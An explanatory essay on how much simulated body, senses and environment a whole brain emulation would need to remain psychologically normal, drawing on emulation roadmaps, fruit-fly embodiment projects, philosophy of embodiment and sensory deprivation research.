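# How much simulated body and environment an emulated human mind needs to stay psychologically normal

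## What a brain emulation is and why it would need a body

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would have. Popular accounts call this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human being. An emulated brain would also need substitutes for a body and the world around it, because a brain constantly receives signals from the eyes, skin, muscles and gut and sends signals back. Nobody knows how good those substitutes must be for the person to stay sane, keep their character and reason as before.

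### Emulation and simulation

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where it means reproducing the low-level workings of one machine on another. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail.

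They define simulation and emulation formally. The original system has state x(t) at time t, inputs I and outputs O. A rule f determines the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns states into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F also matches f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the model's internal workings match the original's, not because G was chosen to make them match.

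Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, compare an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style and opinions well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

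An emulation can't be expected to match a brain exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept an emulation that diverges, provided it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same disturbances. The emulated person's thoughts on a given afternoon may differ from the original's, as long as they are thoughts the original could have had.

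The definition also holds only for given inputs, many of which come from the body. If a flawless brain emulation receives no signals from its legs, or receives all its signals a fraction of a second late, it will do what the original brain would have done under those conditions, which might be to become confused or panic. A more accurate brain model would not prevent this, because the original brain would have reacted the same way.

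### The loop between brain, body and surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom split the system into a brain emulator, a body simulator and an environment simulator. Suppose the emulated person reaches for a cup of coffee.

The brain emulator runs the model of the brain and its chemistry, producing, among other activity, the signals that would travel down a living person's spinal cord to the arm. The body simulator uses these signals to compute which muscles contract and where the arm goes (a simpler design skips the muscles and converts the signals directly into movement). The environment simulator tracks the table, the cup and the light in the room. Its physics engine computes when the fingers meet the handle, what forces result and how the cup moves. It then returns the light, the scrape of china on wood and the pressure on the fingertips that would reach a body in that position. The body simulator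 converts these into nerve signals, adds signals about stretched muscles and bent joints, and passes them all to the brain emulator. If the cup is heavier than it looked, the grip tightens and the cycle repeats. Such corrections happen throughout the reach.

A supervising program would allocate computing power, make backups and collect diagnostic data. People outside could most easily send messages through the environment simulator, for example as a letter on a virtual table. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe a version in which the emulated brain controls a robot, or a living body fitted with nerve interfaces. In that version, the body simulator only has to translate between neural activity and the hardware.

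It is not obvious where to draw the line between the emulated brain and the simulated body. The spinal cord stores learned movement patterns, which an emulation of the brain alone would lose. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a generic cord model might adapt to the emulated brain, but that this could take months of subjective time, during which the simulated body would be more or less paralysed. Including the person's own cord seems to require little extra computation, since it contains about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain.

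The loop has to carry more than the five senses of everyday speech.

| Sense | What it reports | During the reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outward senses: sight, hearing, smell, taste, and touch with temperature and pain | Things outside the body or in contact with it | Where the cup stands, the smell of the coffee, the warmth of the handle |
| Proprioception | Where the limbs are and how they move | How far the elbow has opened, even with the eyes shut |
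| Vestibular sense | Gravity, tilt and head movement, from the inner ear | The slight tip of the head as the person leans forward |
| Interoception | The body's inner state, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature | The thirst that started the whole thing |

Ordinary virtual reality supplies mainly sight and sound, because the user's own body provides the other sensations. An emulation has no biological body, so it would lack those sensations unless someone simulated them. Sandberg and Bostrom treat interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, mostly as chemistry, and suggest that fairly simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones might be enough.

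They say an early emulation could start with some senses missing, and that a short run needs only enough body and world to keep the brain model functioning. For long runs of a human mind, they call embodiment and communication important, and cite a 1966 study by Zubek and Macneill for the finding that people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Their roadmap therefore has two standards, an "adequate" simulation that lets the emulation function and a "convincing" one that feels like the original body or world.

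### Why AI safety has a stake in this

Zanichelli and colleagues write that people want brain emulations in order to understand how brains work, test psychiatric and neurological treatments faster, and develop AI systems built like human minds, which might be easier to align with human values.

One proposal is to emulate researchers whom people already trust. Nobody can yet determine an artificial system's values from its design, but a scientist's colleagues may have watched her work for twenty years and know how she handles mistakes, temptations and orders she disagrees with. If an emulation of her thinks as she does, people who trust her have grounds to trust it, and they can run it fast or in many copies on problems that are too much for one person.

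This argument holds only if an emulation of the scientist thinks as she does. An error in the scan could make that false, and so could attaching a perfect scan to a poor body. An emulated scientist who feels detached from her own hands, cannot sleep and has begun to doubt that her surroundings exist may still pass every test of arithmetic, but her colleagues' trust is based on the track record of someone in a different condition. The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues does not address this problem, since it explicitly excludes questions of consciousness and of whether personality would survive.

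### How far embodied emulation has got

Emulating a human brain is still far beyond current technology. As of September 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses (the contacts between neurons) was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Human proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Computing clusters have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but with highly simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring.

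The most advanced work on joining a brain model to a body is on the fruit fly, for which researchers have complete connectomes, or wiring diagrams of the neurons and synapses. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

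Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes a combination of existing parts. The brain is a published model of about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, joined to another published model of the fly's visual system. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical model with 87 joints that other researchers made from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The brain and body models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Sugar on a leg or "virtual dust" on an antenna activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes its response. The software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and turns it into instructions such as "forward", "turn" or "groom".

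Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, control the walking. A fly has over a thousand descending neurons, and Eon used only a few. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each stimulus drives the brain and how strongly each neuron drives the body. They call the visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

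Critics focused on the controllers. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, turn commands into steps, and that Eon modelled none of them. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a related point in *The digital sphinx*. They attached the 302-neuron connectome of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained the connecting software by trial and error until the fly walked. One peer reviewer at the journal eLife concluded that matching outputs does not mean emulating the internal dynamics, the same distinction made in 2008.

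The worm experiment does not quite reproduce Eon's method. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon, too, joined its parts by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, but Eon itself describes imitation-trained controllers and hand-set links. The reviewers also complained that Brunton's group had not run the obvious control, a randomly wired network in place of the worm's. But the main criticism does not depend on the worm experiment, and Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, told the magazine that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

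In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that an untrained fly model with both a brain and a nerve cord reached 95% of 32 odour sources in a set of virtual arenas. With its wiring shuffled, it reached 18%, which suggested that the behaviour came from the wiring itself. A month later, in *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system. His version reached 71% of the sources and also did far worse when shuffled. But when he switched off a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with more odour, the fly found food no more often than a random walker. The network had been contributing a single number, which set the rule's strength and direction. When he fixed that number, the intact, shuffled and damaged networks all navigated about equally well.

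Both papers are preprints. The rebuild's author filled gaps in the published description with his own choices, and his rebuild missed the fidelity target he had set in advance. His evidence on this point is still better than the other paper's, because when he removed the suspected cause, the effect disappeared.

Muñoz Arias put two complete fly nervous systems, one female and one male, into simulated bodies. The wiring alone could make a fly extend its proboscis towards sugar and stiffen a leg that was pushed. The leg reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. Neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without an engineered controller. Muñoz Arias suggests several possible reasons, including that a connectome records how many synapses join two neurons but not how strong they are, and that his model omits most of the chemical signalling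 that adjusts neurons.

The simulated flies show why calm, normal movement is not enough to establish that an emulated person is well. A body simulator that controls gait and balance on its own can make a figure walk calmly across a virtual room whatever state the brain emulation is in. Flies also can't report how their new bodies feel.

Larger projects are mostly still plans. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that Eon hopes to emulate a mouse next. A mouse brain has over 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years. By the definitions above, a model trained to match recordings is a simulation until someone shows that its inner workings also match the brain's.

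### Why the human evidence is indirect

No emulated person exists to study, so evidence about people has to come from patients who have lost some bodily signals, volunteers in sensory isolation and users of virtual reality, all of whom still have a living body.

Someone wearing a virtual reality headset sees a simulated room, but their brain still receives accurate signals from their real body, including their heartbeat, their breathing, the pressure of the chair and the pull of gravity on their inner ear. An emulation would receive such signals only if the body simulator produced them, so a flaw that a headset user easily tolerates might do more harm to an emulated person. Experience with headsets can also overstate the problems an emulation would face. Virtual reality often makes people sick, probably because their eyes detect motion while their inner ear does not. An emulation would receive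 both signals from the same simulated head, so they could agree.

Patients tell us more about the long run, since some live without a sense for decades. But they have usually lost only one kind of signal, and have had months or years to learn to work around the loss. An emulated person would wake up with every signal replaced at once. Illness can also damage mood or thinking directly, which makes it hard to tell how much of a patient's trouble comes from the missing signals.

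If an experiment shows that the brain uses a certain signal for a certain job, an emulated brain should use it too, because an emulation by definition works the same way. Findings about how much loss a person can tolerate are less safe to apply to an emulation, because researchers measured that tolerance in people who still had the rest of their bodies.

Most virtual-reality experiments are also short, often well under an hour, so they provide little evidence about the effects of living in a virtual body for years. Many rely on questionnaires, which are open to demand characteristics, meaning cues that let participants guess what the experimenter expects and so influence what they report. For example, a volunteer might watch a brush stroke a virtual hand while a real brush strokes her own, then rate the statement "I felt as if the virtual hand were mine." She can guess what the study is about,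 so her rating may reflect a real change in feeling, a wish to be helpful, or both. Measures that are harder to fake, such as a change in sweating when something threatens the virtual hand, reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because expectation can affect the body too.

Researchers usually check a surprising result by replication, repeating the study with new participants, preferably in another laboratory, to see whether the effect returns. If nobody has repeated a small study, researchers cannot tell from its data alone whether the effect is real or the result of a lucky sample. But even an effect replicated in ten laboratories has been found only in people with living bodies, so it may not apply to an emulation.

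## Setting the standard: an adequate body or a convincing one

Someone who builds a body simulator has to decide how much detail to include. A simulated hand could have only five fingers that bend, or it could also have sweat glands. Sandberg and Bostrom say the right level depends on what the emulation is for, and they define two standards, adequate and convincing, separately for the body and for its surroundings.

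### What the two standards measure

An adequate body gives the brain emulation enough of the right information to function and act, and a convincing one feels nearly or exactly like the original body. An adequate environment supplies enough input to activate the brain emulation and lets it interact well enough for researchers to evaluate its state. In a convincing environment, the emulated person finds it hard or impossible to tell the signals from reality.

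Sandberg and Bostrom think that early emulation needs only an adequate body and environment, and in 2008 they thought the tools for an adequate environment probably already existed. They named game engines with built-in physics and the online world Second Life, which cover only sight and sound but might be good enough for testing. For the body, they pointed to a human model with 200 rigid bones that ran on an ordinary workstation. They expected that standing and walking might need fairly complex models, because both depend on constant interaction between mechanics and nerve signals. A newly started emulation might also have to learn to use its body.

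They write that convincing surroundings might be necessary only where the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals is at stake. They think a person might adapt to merely adequate surroundings, but would probably find them confining or short of stimulation. Long-term well-being is at stake for anyone who plans to run an emulated human for longer than a test.

They offer hardly any evidence for it. Their passage on well-being cites no study, and most of the research around it comes from biomechanics and computer graphics, which shows what engineers can build but very little about how people would fare in it. Elsewhere they cite the 1966 deprivation study, but losing sensation or movement is much more extreme than living in an adequate simulation. Even if deprivation harms people within days, we still wouldn't know whether a person with decent vision, passable hands and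 no sense of smell would be fine for thirty years.

"Adequate" is about whether the emulation works, and "convincing" is about whether the person notices a difference. Either standard could be a poor guide to mental health. A visibly artificial world with friends and useful work might be a good place to live, while an exact copy of a prison cell or of a body with severe arthritis would be convincing but bad for the person. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that pain from simulated inflammation may be unnecessary realism.

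Their success criteria for the brain emulation don't ensure that it is psychologically normal. An "individual brain emulation" succeeds if its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. A severely depressed emulation could pass, because a depressed woman may still resemble her former self more than she resembles anyone else. They also list, but do not pursue, a personalized Turing test, in which people who knew the original try to tell whether they are dealing with the original or the emulation. This test would catch more problems than comparing brain activity would, but people often hide distress from their friends.

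### A generic body or the original one

Even a convincing body could be the wrong goal if a person does just as well in a different body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two positions on this and leave the choice to future experiments.

According to one view, a faithful emulation could require reconstructing the person's original body. The brain and spinal cord adapt to limbs of a certain length, weight and strength as a person learns to move, so those skills might be useless in a generic body. Hormones and other body chemistry also constantly influence the brain. Capturing someone's temperament and drives might therefore require simulating their own body chemistry.

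The other position is that identity lies in the long-term memories and personality traits held in the brain, while hormonal influences and moods come and go. People lose limbs and organs, or receive artificial replacements for the cochlea or retina, and remain who they were. The brain also has orderly maps of the body's senses and movements, and engineers could connect a substitute body to these. On this view, an adequate body only needs to provide a working feedback loop with the environment, as long as the brain emulation can adapt.

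Zanichelli and colleagues credit the case for the original body to the 2008 roadmap, but the roadmap's support for it is doubtful. Sandberg and Bostrom do discuss learned skills in the spinal cord and the influence of body chemistry, but they assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. They also note that people with spinal injuries keep their personal identity.

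The argument from skills points to a delay more than a permanent loss. If a violinist's brain adapted to her arms, it could adapt to new ones, although she might play badly for months. Some details of the body may still matter a good deal. Cosmelli and Thompson's *Embodiment or Envatment?* describes experiments in which infant ferrets heard through simulated adult ears. As the animals grew, changes in how their auditory cortex represented space seemed to come entirely from changes in the ears and other non-neural structures. An emulated person given somebody else's ears might at first hear sounds in the wrong places.

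Adaptation also requires a more complex brain model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power that an emulation would need without including long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in connections through which a brain learns. They acknowledge that such an emulation could not form new memories. Presumably it could not learn to use a new body either. A project that saves money by simplifying the brain model in this way would need a body that fits from the start.

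The argument from chemistry is stronger. A living person's moods and hormone levels are temporary because the body keeps changing. In a body simulator, a wrong setting stays wrong until somebody corrects it, so a simulated thyroid that runs low can affect a person's mood for years. This is a good reason to match the person's usual hormone levels and daily rhythms, but not to reproduce every compound in their blood.

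Patients with lost limbs or cochlear implants show that identity survives a great deal of bodily change, but keeping one's identity is a weaker standard than staying psychologically normal. A man can lose both legs, remain himself in every sense that matters to his family, and be miserable for years.

### Why a working vat would be a body

Both positions start with a brain and then ask what to attach to it. The philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli doubt that anyone can separate the brain from its body and environment so neatly. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), they challenge a familiar thought experiment in which a supercomputer stimulates a brain in a vat and gives it experiences just like an ordinary person's. They ask what engineers would have to build to make this happen.

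1. The brain needs blood or a similar fluid, and the supply to each region has to follow the activity of the neurons there. The vat therefore needs a responsive circulation, with pumps and some way to replace oxygen and glucose.
2. Much of the brain's activity arises from within, so no outside controller can schedule the supply in advance. The vat has to respond to the brain, and the brain has to help regulate the vat. In a living body, for instance, the brain can trigger the release of cortisol and adrenaline, which raise the level of glucose in the blood.
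3. Signals from the senses have to follow the brain's own commands. If the brain turns the eyes to the left, the scene has to shift to match, and nobody could store a response to every possible sequence of movements.
4. Every stimulus disturbs the brain's internal balance. The sensory equipment therefore has to work together with the life support.
5. The engineers have now built a system that sustains itself and controls its own exchange with the world through senses and movement. That is what Thompson and Cosmelli mean by a body.

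They conclude that any vat that worked well enough would be a surrogate body. They also argue that if nobody can disconnect the brain from every kind of body without changing its activity, the physical basis of consciousness probably includes the body. By consciousness they mean mainly being conscious at all, rather than having a particular experience, such as seeing red.

In a passage of *Descartes' Error* that Thompson and Cosmelli quote, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio imagines feeding realistic bodily signals into the cut nerves of a disembodied brain. This would amount to building a substitute body, he writes, and would confirm that a "normally minded brain" needs "body-type inputs". He doubts, though, that the signals would match those that arise when a brain is evaluating something. For example, when a man reads a letter as bad news, his stomach tightens, and the tightness affects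 how bad the news feels. A recording of somebody's stomach would not work here, because the signal has to depend on how this man interprets this letter.

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro finds Damasio's position confused. He sees no reason why the mind would not be normal if the artificial inputs matched the real ones exactly, and if they can't match, the thought experiment cannot be set up. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by pointing out that two brains with identical inputs can still drift apart, because small differences grow and because most inputs result from the brain's own activity. This is a good reply if the inputs are recordings, but it is less persuasive for a simulator that responds to the brain as the old body would have done. The emulation might diverge from the original but could stay within the range that Sandberg and Bostrom accept, and the reply doesn't explain why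 it would be abnormal.

Damasio's remark comes closer than anything else in this literature to answering how much body a normal mind needs. But it is a prediction from his theory of how the brain maps the body, and he had no experiment to support it.

### Cause or component

The philosopher Ned Block thinks arguments of this kind confuse what causes an experience with what the experience consists of. He was criticising a related theory by Alva Noë, who holds that perceiving is a bodily skill. As Thompson and Cosmelli present him, Block holds that having a body and moving it helps cause the right pattern of brain activity, but the pattern alone determines the experience. A brain in the right state that formed by chance from drifting particles would therefore have the same experience without a body.

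Thompson and Cosmelli reply that a stomach outside a body could go through all its usual internal states without digesting anything, and that an isolated brain would likewise experience nothing. The comparison assumes what they need to prove, since Block would deny that experience resembles digestion in this respect. They give a better reply in their companion paper, where they argue that nobody has a clear test for separating causes from components in a system where every part affects every other.

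The philosopher Andy Clark takes a middle position in *Pressing the Flesh* (2008). He answers Block partly by accepting the distinction and insisting that "mere" causes can still be important and surprising. He also thinks the body may be a true component of a few experiences. He doubts that anyone can really imagine creatures that act flawlessly, plan climbs and never feel surprised at their success, yet see the world upside down. He ends by speculating that a body is whatever plays a certain role in a larger functional organization, which would seem to leave room for a simulated one.

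On consciousness in general, Clark is closer to Block. *Spreading the Joy?* (Clark, 2009) discusses blind people who wear a camera that turns images into touches on the back or tongue. The touches begin to seem like vision only once the wearer learns how moving the camera changes them. Noë takes this as evidence that experience depends on the whole loop of movement and sensation. Clark replies that the loop may only train the brain, and that brain activity may then be enough for the experience. He concedes that the argument from the entanglement of brain and body is better than its rivals, but thinks some empirical evidence counts against it.

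One of his arguments is that conscious experience may depend on brain activity with millisecond timing, and that signals passing through the body may be too slow to take part in it. Thompson and Cosmelli object that light crosses the eye in a fraction of the time the brain needs to build up coordinated activity. They add that being awake and conscious is a slowly changing state.

The designer of a body simulator doesn't have to wait for this debate to be settled. Both sides agree that bodily signals affect experience, so an emulated person who lacks them may well feel different whether the body is a cause or a component. Clark's point about training also implies that an emulation could pass its early tests and deteriorate later. An adult's brain would enter the emulation after decades of training by a living body, so it might cope well with a poor substitute at first. But if bodily loops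 can tune a brain, the poor substitute would keep tuning it.

### Whether the body has to be alive

Thompson and Cosmelli wrote about living brains. An emulated brain has no tissue to feed, so it would not die if its simulated glucose ran out. It would behave like a starved brain if the model included the effects of glucose on neurons, and carry on as before if the model left them out.

Part of their account favours simulation. They say that a surrogate body need not be made of the same material as ours, as long as its functional organization is similar enough. A simulated body could have such an organization, in which its cortisol could raise its glucose, the glucose could change how the emulated neurons fire, and the neurons could adjust the cortisol.

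But they also require the sensory and motor equipment to be "real (synthetic, not virtual)", and Cosmelli and Thompson add that the whole system must regulate the flow of matter and energy through itself. A simulated body doesn't meet that requirement, because it regulates only simulated blood sugar while someone else supplies its electricity. A robot body would give the emulation real senses and limbs, but the emulation would still fail the energy requirement unless it managed its own power supply.

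Their case against virtual equipment is weak. They borrow it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that no computer could calculate the right sensory signals fast enough, and that storing them all in advance is impossible. But a simulator doesn't have to store them all, because it can compute the result of each movement after the person makes it, as a video game does. As for speed, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating surroundings good enough to convince every sense would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power of the brain emulation. Nobody has tested that estimate, but it suggests that anyone able to run the brain emulation could also run the simulated surroundings.

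The energy requirement is harder to dismiss because it follows from Thompson and Cosmelli's view that consciousness is a process by which a living organism regulates itself. If they are right, an emulated person may have no experiences at all, however good the body simulator, because neither the emulated brain nor the simulated body is alive. This would be a serious objection to emulating people, but it doesn't help in deciding which simulated body to build.

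Thompson and Cosmelli's argument implies that a body simulator must respond to the brain through the body's internal processes as well as through the outside world, so a heartbeat that did not change with fear would be a defect even if the person could walk and talk without trouble. The argument leaves open how detailed these responses must be and whether a brain could be conscious with imperfectly matched inputs.

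### What "psychologically normal" should mean

Sandberg and Bostrom refer to long-term mental well-being in their chapter on surroundings but don't explain how to recognise it. A usable definition must include four things: intact thinking, a stable mood, no lasting dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings), and the same values and judgement as the original person.

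The standard for an emulation's psychology is the original person, not an ideal of health. Someone who was gloomy and argumentative before the scan should still be so afterward. A stable mood also allows for grief or alarm when there is a reason for it, and learning that one is an emulation could be one.

Each part can fail while the others hold. A cheerful emulation with altered values might be the most dangerous failure for people who rely on the original's good character, because it would have no complaints to prompt an investigation.

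None of the four means much without a stated duration. The table gives one reasonable way to set the requirements for a short test and for a long life.

| Part | One-hour test | Ten-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Follows a conversation and solves problems that the original could solve | Keeps learning and shows no lasting decline in memory, concentration or planning |
| Mood | Shows no panic or distress beyond what the situation explains | Recovers from setbacks and has no long periods of depression, anxiety or emotional flatness that the original would not have had |
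| Dissociation | Any sense of unreality on waking fades before the end | Any such episodes are brief and do not disrupt work or relationships |
| Values and judgement | Answers dilemmas much as the original did before the scan | Changes its mind gradually, for reasons that the original would have understood |

An hour is too short to detect some of the most likely problems. Psychiatrists usually diagnose depression only after about two weeks of symptoms, so if an emulation seems content for an afternoon, that rules out little besides immediate panic. Someone who runs an emulation for an hour at a time, always restarting it from the same saved state, can accept a lower standard than someone who runs it continuously for a thousand hours. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest that a brain model meant to run for only a few days could probably omit the growth of new neurons, which takes more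 than a week.

The duration has to be measured in the emulated person's own time. At a hundred times normal speed, ten of their years would pass in about five weeks, and a supervisor who checked in weekly would visit roughly once every two years by their clock.

The requirement on values also becomes difficult to apply over ten years. Living people change their minds in that time, so an emulation does not fail merely by disagreeing with its former self. The fair comparison is with the range of people the original might have become in similar circumstances, much as Sandberg and Bostrom allow for chaotic divergence. But nobody can observe that range, because each person lives only one of those possible lives.

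## What happens when a brain's input or output is cut off

A healthy brain starts to fail when its body supplies too few signals. Nobody has removed every signal from a living person, but in the 1950s and 1960s psychologists deprived paid volunteers of most sight, sound and touch for days at a time. Illness and surgery have also cut some people's brains off from their senses or muscles for years.

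### The McGill experiments

In 1951 Donald Hebb's group at McGill University in Montreal began to study how monotony affects people, to understand brainwashing and why radar operators stop noticing things. Bexton, Heron and Scott published an experiment in 1954 in which 22 male students lay on a soft bed in a small, lit, sound-damped cubicle. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited what their hands could feel, and a steady hum covered other sounds. The students got up only to eat and use the toilet. They earned $20 a day, and most left after two or three days.

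The students grew restless and irritable, could not concentrate and brooded over imagined injustices. They did worse at anagrams, number problems and tests of verbal fluency, though they could still repeat strings of digits. Many hallucinated. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that one saw giant false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and that two felt they had a second body lying beside them. When students came out after several days in the cubicle, walls seemed to bulge and people seemed to change size. The students had also heard one-sided recordings in favour of psychic phenomena, and two weeks later they still believed in ghosts and clairvoyance more than before.

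An early psychiatric review, *Sensory Deprivation*, interpreted such findings to mean that a stable mind depends on adequate perceptual contact with the outside world. If so, an emulation with poor sensory input would become psychologically unstable within its first week.

### What other laboratories could repeat

The most dramatic results were the hardest to replicate. Two decades later, John Zubek, a psychologist who had isolated volunteers for up to 14 days at the University of Manitoba, reviewed the field in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (1972). He reported that laboratories in several countries had looked for the bulging walls seen at McGill and had not found them, even after two weeks of isolation. He suspected that some peculiar mix of procedure, personality and motivation had produced them, and doubted that anyone would ever identify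 it.

How many people hallucinate during sensory deprivation depends mostly on what the experimenter counts as a hallucination. Weinstein and colleagues kept 71 people in sensory deprivation for three days. Afterward, 74% reported seeing things such as lights, patterns or familiar objects, 23% reported seeing something they could not control, and 2% reported seeing something that seemed real, at least at first. Most of what the early papers called hallucination was probably closer to vivid imagery.

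The evidence for a loss of mental ability is stronger, but the loss depends on what replaces the missing signals. Zubek gave the same tests to people who spent a week in darkness and silence and to others who spent a week with constant, patternless light and noise. The first group got worse only at remembering nonsense syllables, while the second group's scores fell in arithmetic, abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and spatial visualization, among others. Filling an emulation's unused sensory channels with static may therefore do more harm than leaving them silent.

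The effects of deprivation also depend on the task. After a day of it, people told stories at least a third shorter than before, a result that the same researchers repeated and a Japanese laboratory confirmed. Rote learning, however, often improved. In one experiment, memory for meaningful material was best after 24 hours and had declined after 36, so a one-day test could have missed the harm.

Sensory deprivation also slowed the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly ten cycles per second recorded over the back of the head, in almost every study. In Zubek's 14-day experiment it slowed by 0.26 to 3.56 cycles per second, and some abnormalities remained ten days after release. Volunteers also had trouble settling to study or other activities after release, for 3.5 days on average and eight at most. Those whose alpha rhythm had slowed most tended to take longest to recover.

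Other researchers also confirmed the effect on persuasion. People who heard favourable propaganda about Turks during several days of deprivation came to think better of them, and less intelligent volunteers changed their views more. For anyone who relies on an emulated person's judgement, this is a greater concern than hallucinations. A bored emulation might come to believe whatever its few visitors told it, and testing its puzzle-solving would not reveal the change.

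### How much of it was expectation

A volunteer for a sensory deprivation experiment who signs a frightening release form and lies down next to a panic button can probably guess what is supposed to happen. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested whether that expectation alone could produce the symptoms. They put 20 male students, one at a time, in an ordinary well-lit room for four hours. Each student had a desk, comfortable chairs, a sandwich and sheets of numbers to add up if he liked. He could walk around and hear cars and birdsong.

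For ten of the students, the experimenter wore a white coat, took a medical history and left a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray" in view. He asked them to report any hallucinations or disorientation, said that such experiences were not unusual, and showed them a red alarm button. A man in business clothes told the other ten that they were the control group.

The first group became restless and unhappy. Some of them saw the walls waver or the numbers turn into inkblots, and one pressed the button, giving "disorganization of senses" as one of the reasons. Most of the controls added numbers and rested, although one was upset enough to knock on the window three minutes before the end. On 13 of 14 test scores, the first group did worse than the controls or differed from them in the direction earlier deprivation studies had found.

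The experiment was small, only six of the 14 differences passed a lenient statistical threshold, and the experimenter who judged the students' behaviour knew which group each was in. But the combined difference was large, which makes any short study with alarming props hard to interpret. Mind Hacks' *hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a more recent case in which volunteers, who also had a panic button, reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after sitting briefly in a deprivation chamber.

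Orne and Scheibe pointed out that their data cover only expectation, and that real deprivation may have effects of its own. The week-long studies are hard to explain by expectation alone, because arithmetic got worse under patternless light but not in the dark. According to Zubek, the McGill students' visions surprised both the students and the experimenters. Myers, Murphy and Smith came to a similar view in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, after isolating healthy people for four days in a dark, quiet cubicle. Many aspects of behaviour changed, but the changes seemed to depend on much besides the isolation.

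Reduced sensory input can be relaxing when people expect it to be pleasant, as in flotation. In early versions, volunteers hung underwater in a breathing mask, and Zubek reports that no one could stand more than about eight hours. Today's customers lie in the dark in warm, shallow, very salty water for an hour or so, and most find it relaxing. By 1991, *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill) described restricted stimulation as widely regarded as beneficial. In *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2018), 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders had a single one-hour session, and their anxiety fell sharply. The study did not compare them with similar patients who spent the hour doing something else, so hope and quiet rest may account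 for part of the improvement.

An hour with little to see or hear is safe for most people. But someone in a flotation tank still feels their own breathing and heartbeat, often more strongly than usual, and can climb out.

### Losing movement as well as sensation

Sandberg and Bostrom cite only one paper, Zubek and Macneill's *Effects of immobilization* (1966), for their warning about deficits "within a few days". That paper is about people who could not move, so it can support the part of the warning about movement but is the wrong citation for the part about the senses. Zubek's week-long deprivation studies support that part better.

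People in sensory deprivation experiments also lie still, so the effects of losing input are easy to confuse with those of losing movement. Zubek's group tried to separate them. *Adaptation to Prolonged Bedrest in Man* (Greenleaf, Greenleaf and colleagues, 1976) summarizes a 1968 experiment in which 26 students spent a week immobilized in a coffin-like box with normal sights and sounds, while 16 others only lay down. In a 1963 experiment, people who exercised during a week of patternless light and noise showed fewer impairments and hallucinations than those who did not. According to Zubek, exercise also halved the slowing of the alpha rhythm.

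When his group combined total immobility with patternless light and noise for a week, volunteers became worse at judging depth and at seeing that an object stays the same size as it moves away. Neither immobility alone nor the usual deprivation procedures had done this. A designer who has to limit an emulation's sensory input should therefore be cautious about limiting its movement as well.

Some of the harm from lying still comes from its effects on muscles and circulation. Greenleaf and colleagues describe men who spent 70 days in bed without exercise and then could not walk unaided. A simulated body does not have to waste away, so studies of long bed rest probably overstate the harm that stillness would do to an emulation.

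### Why a deprived brain makes its own images

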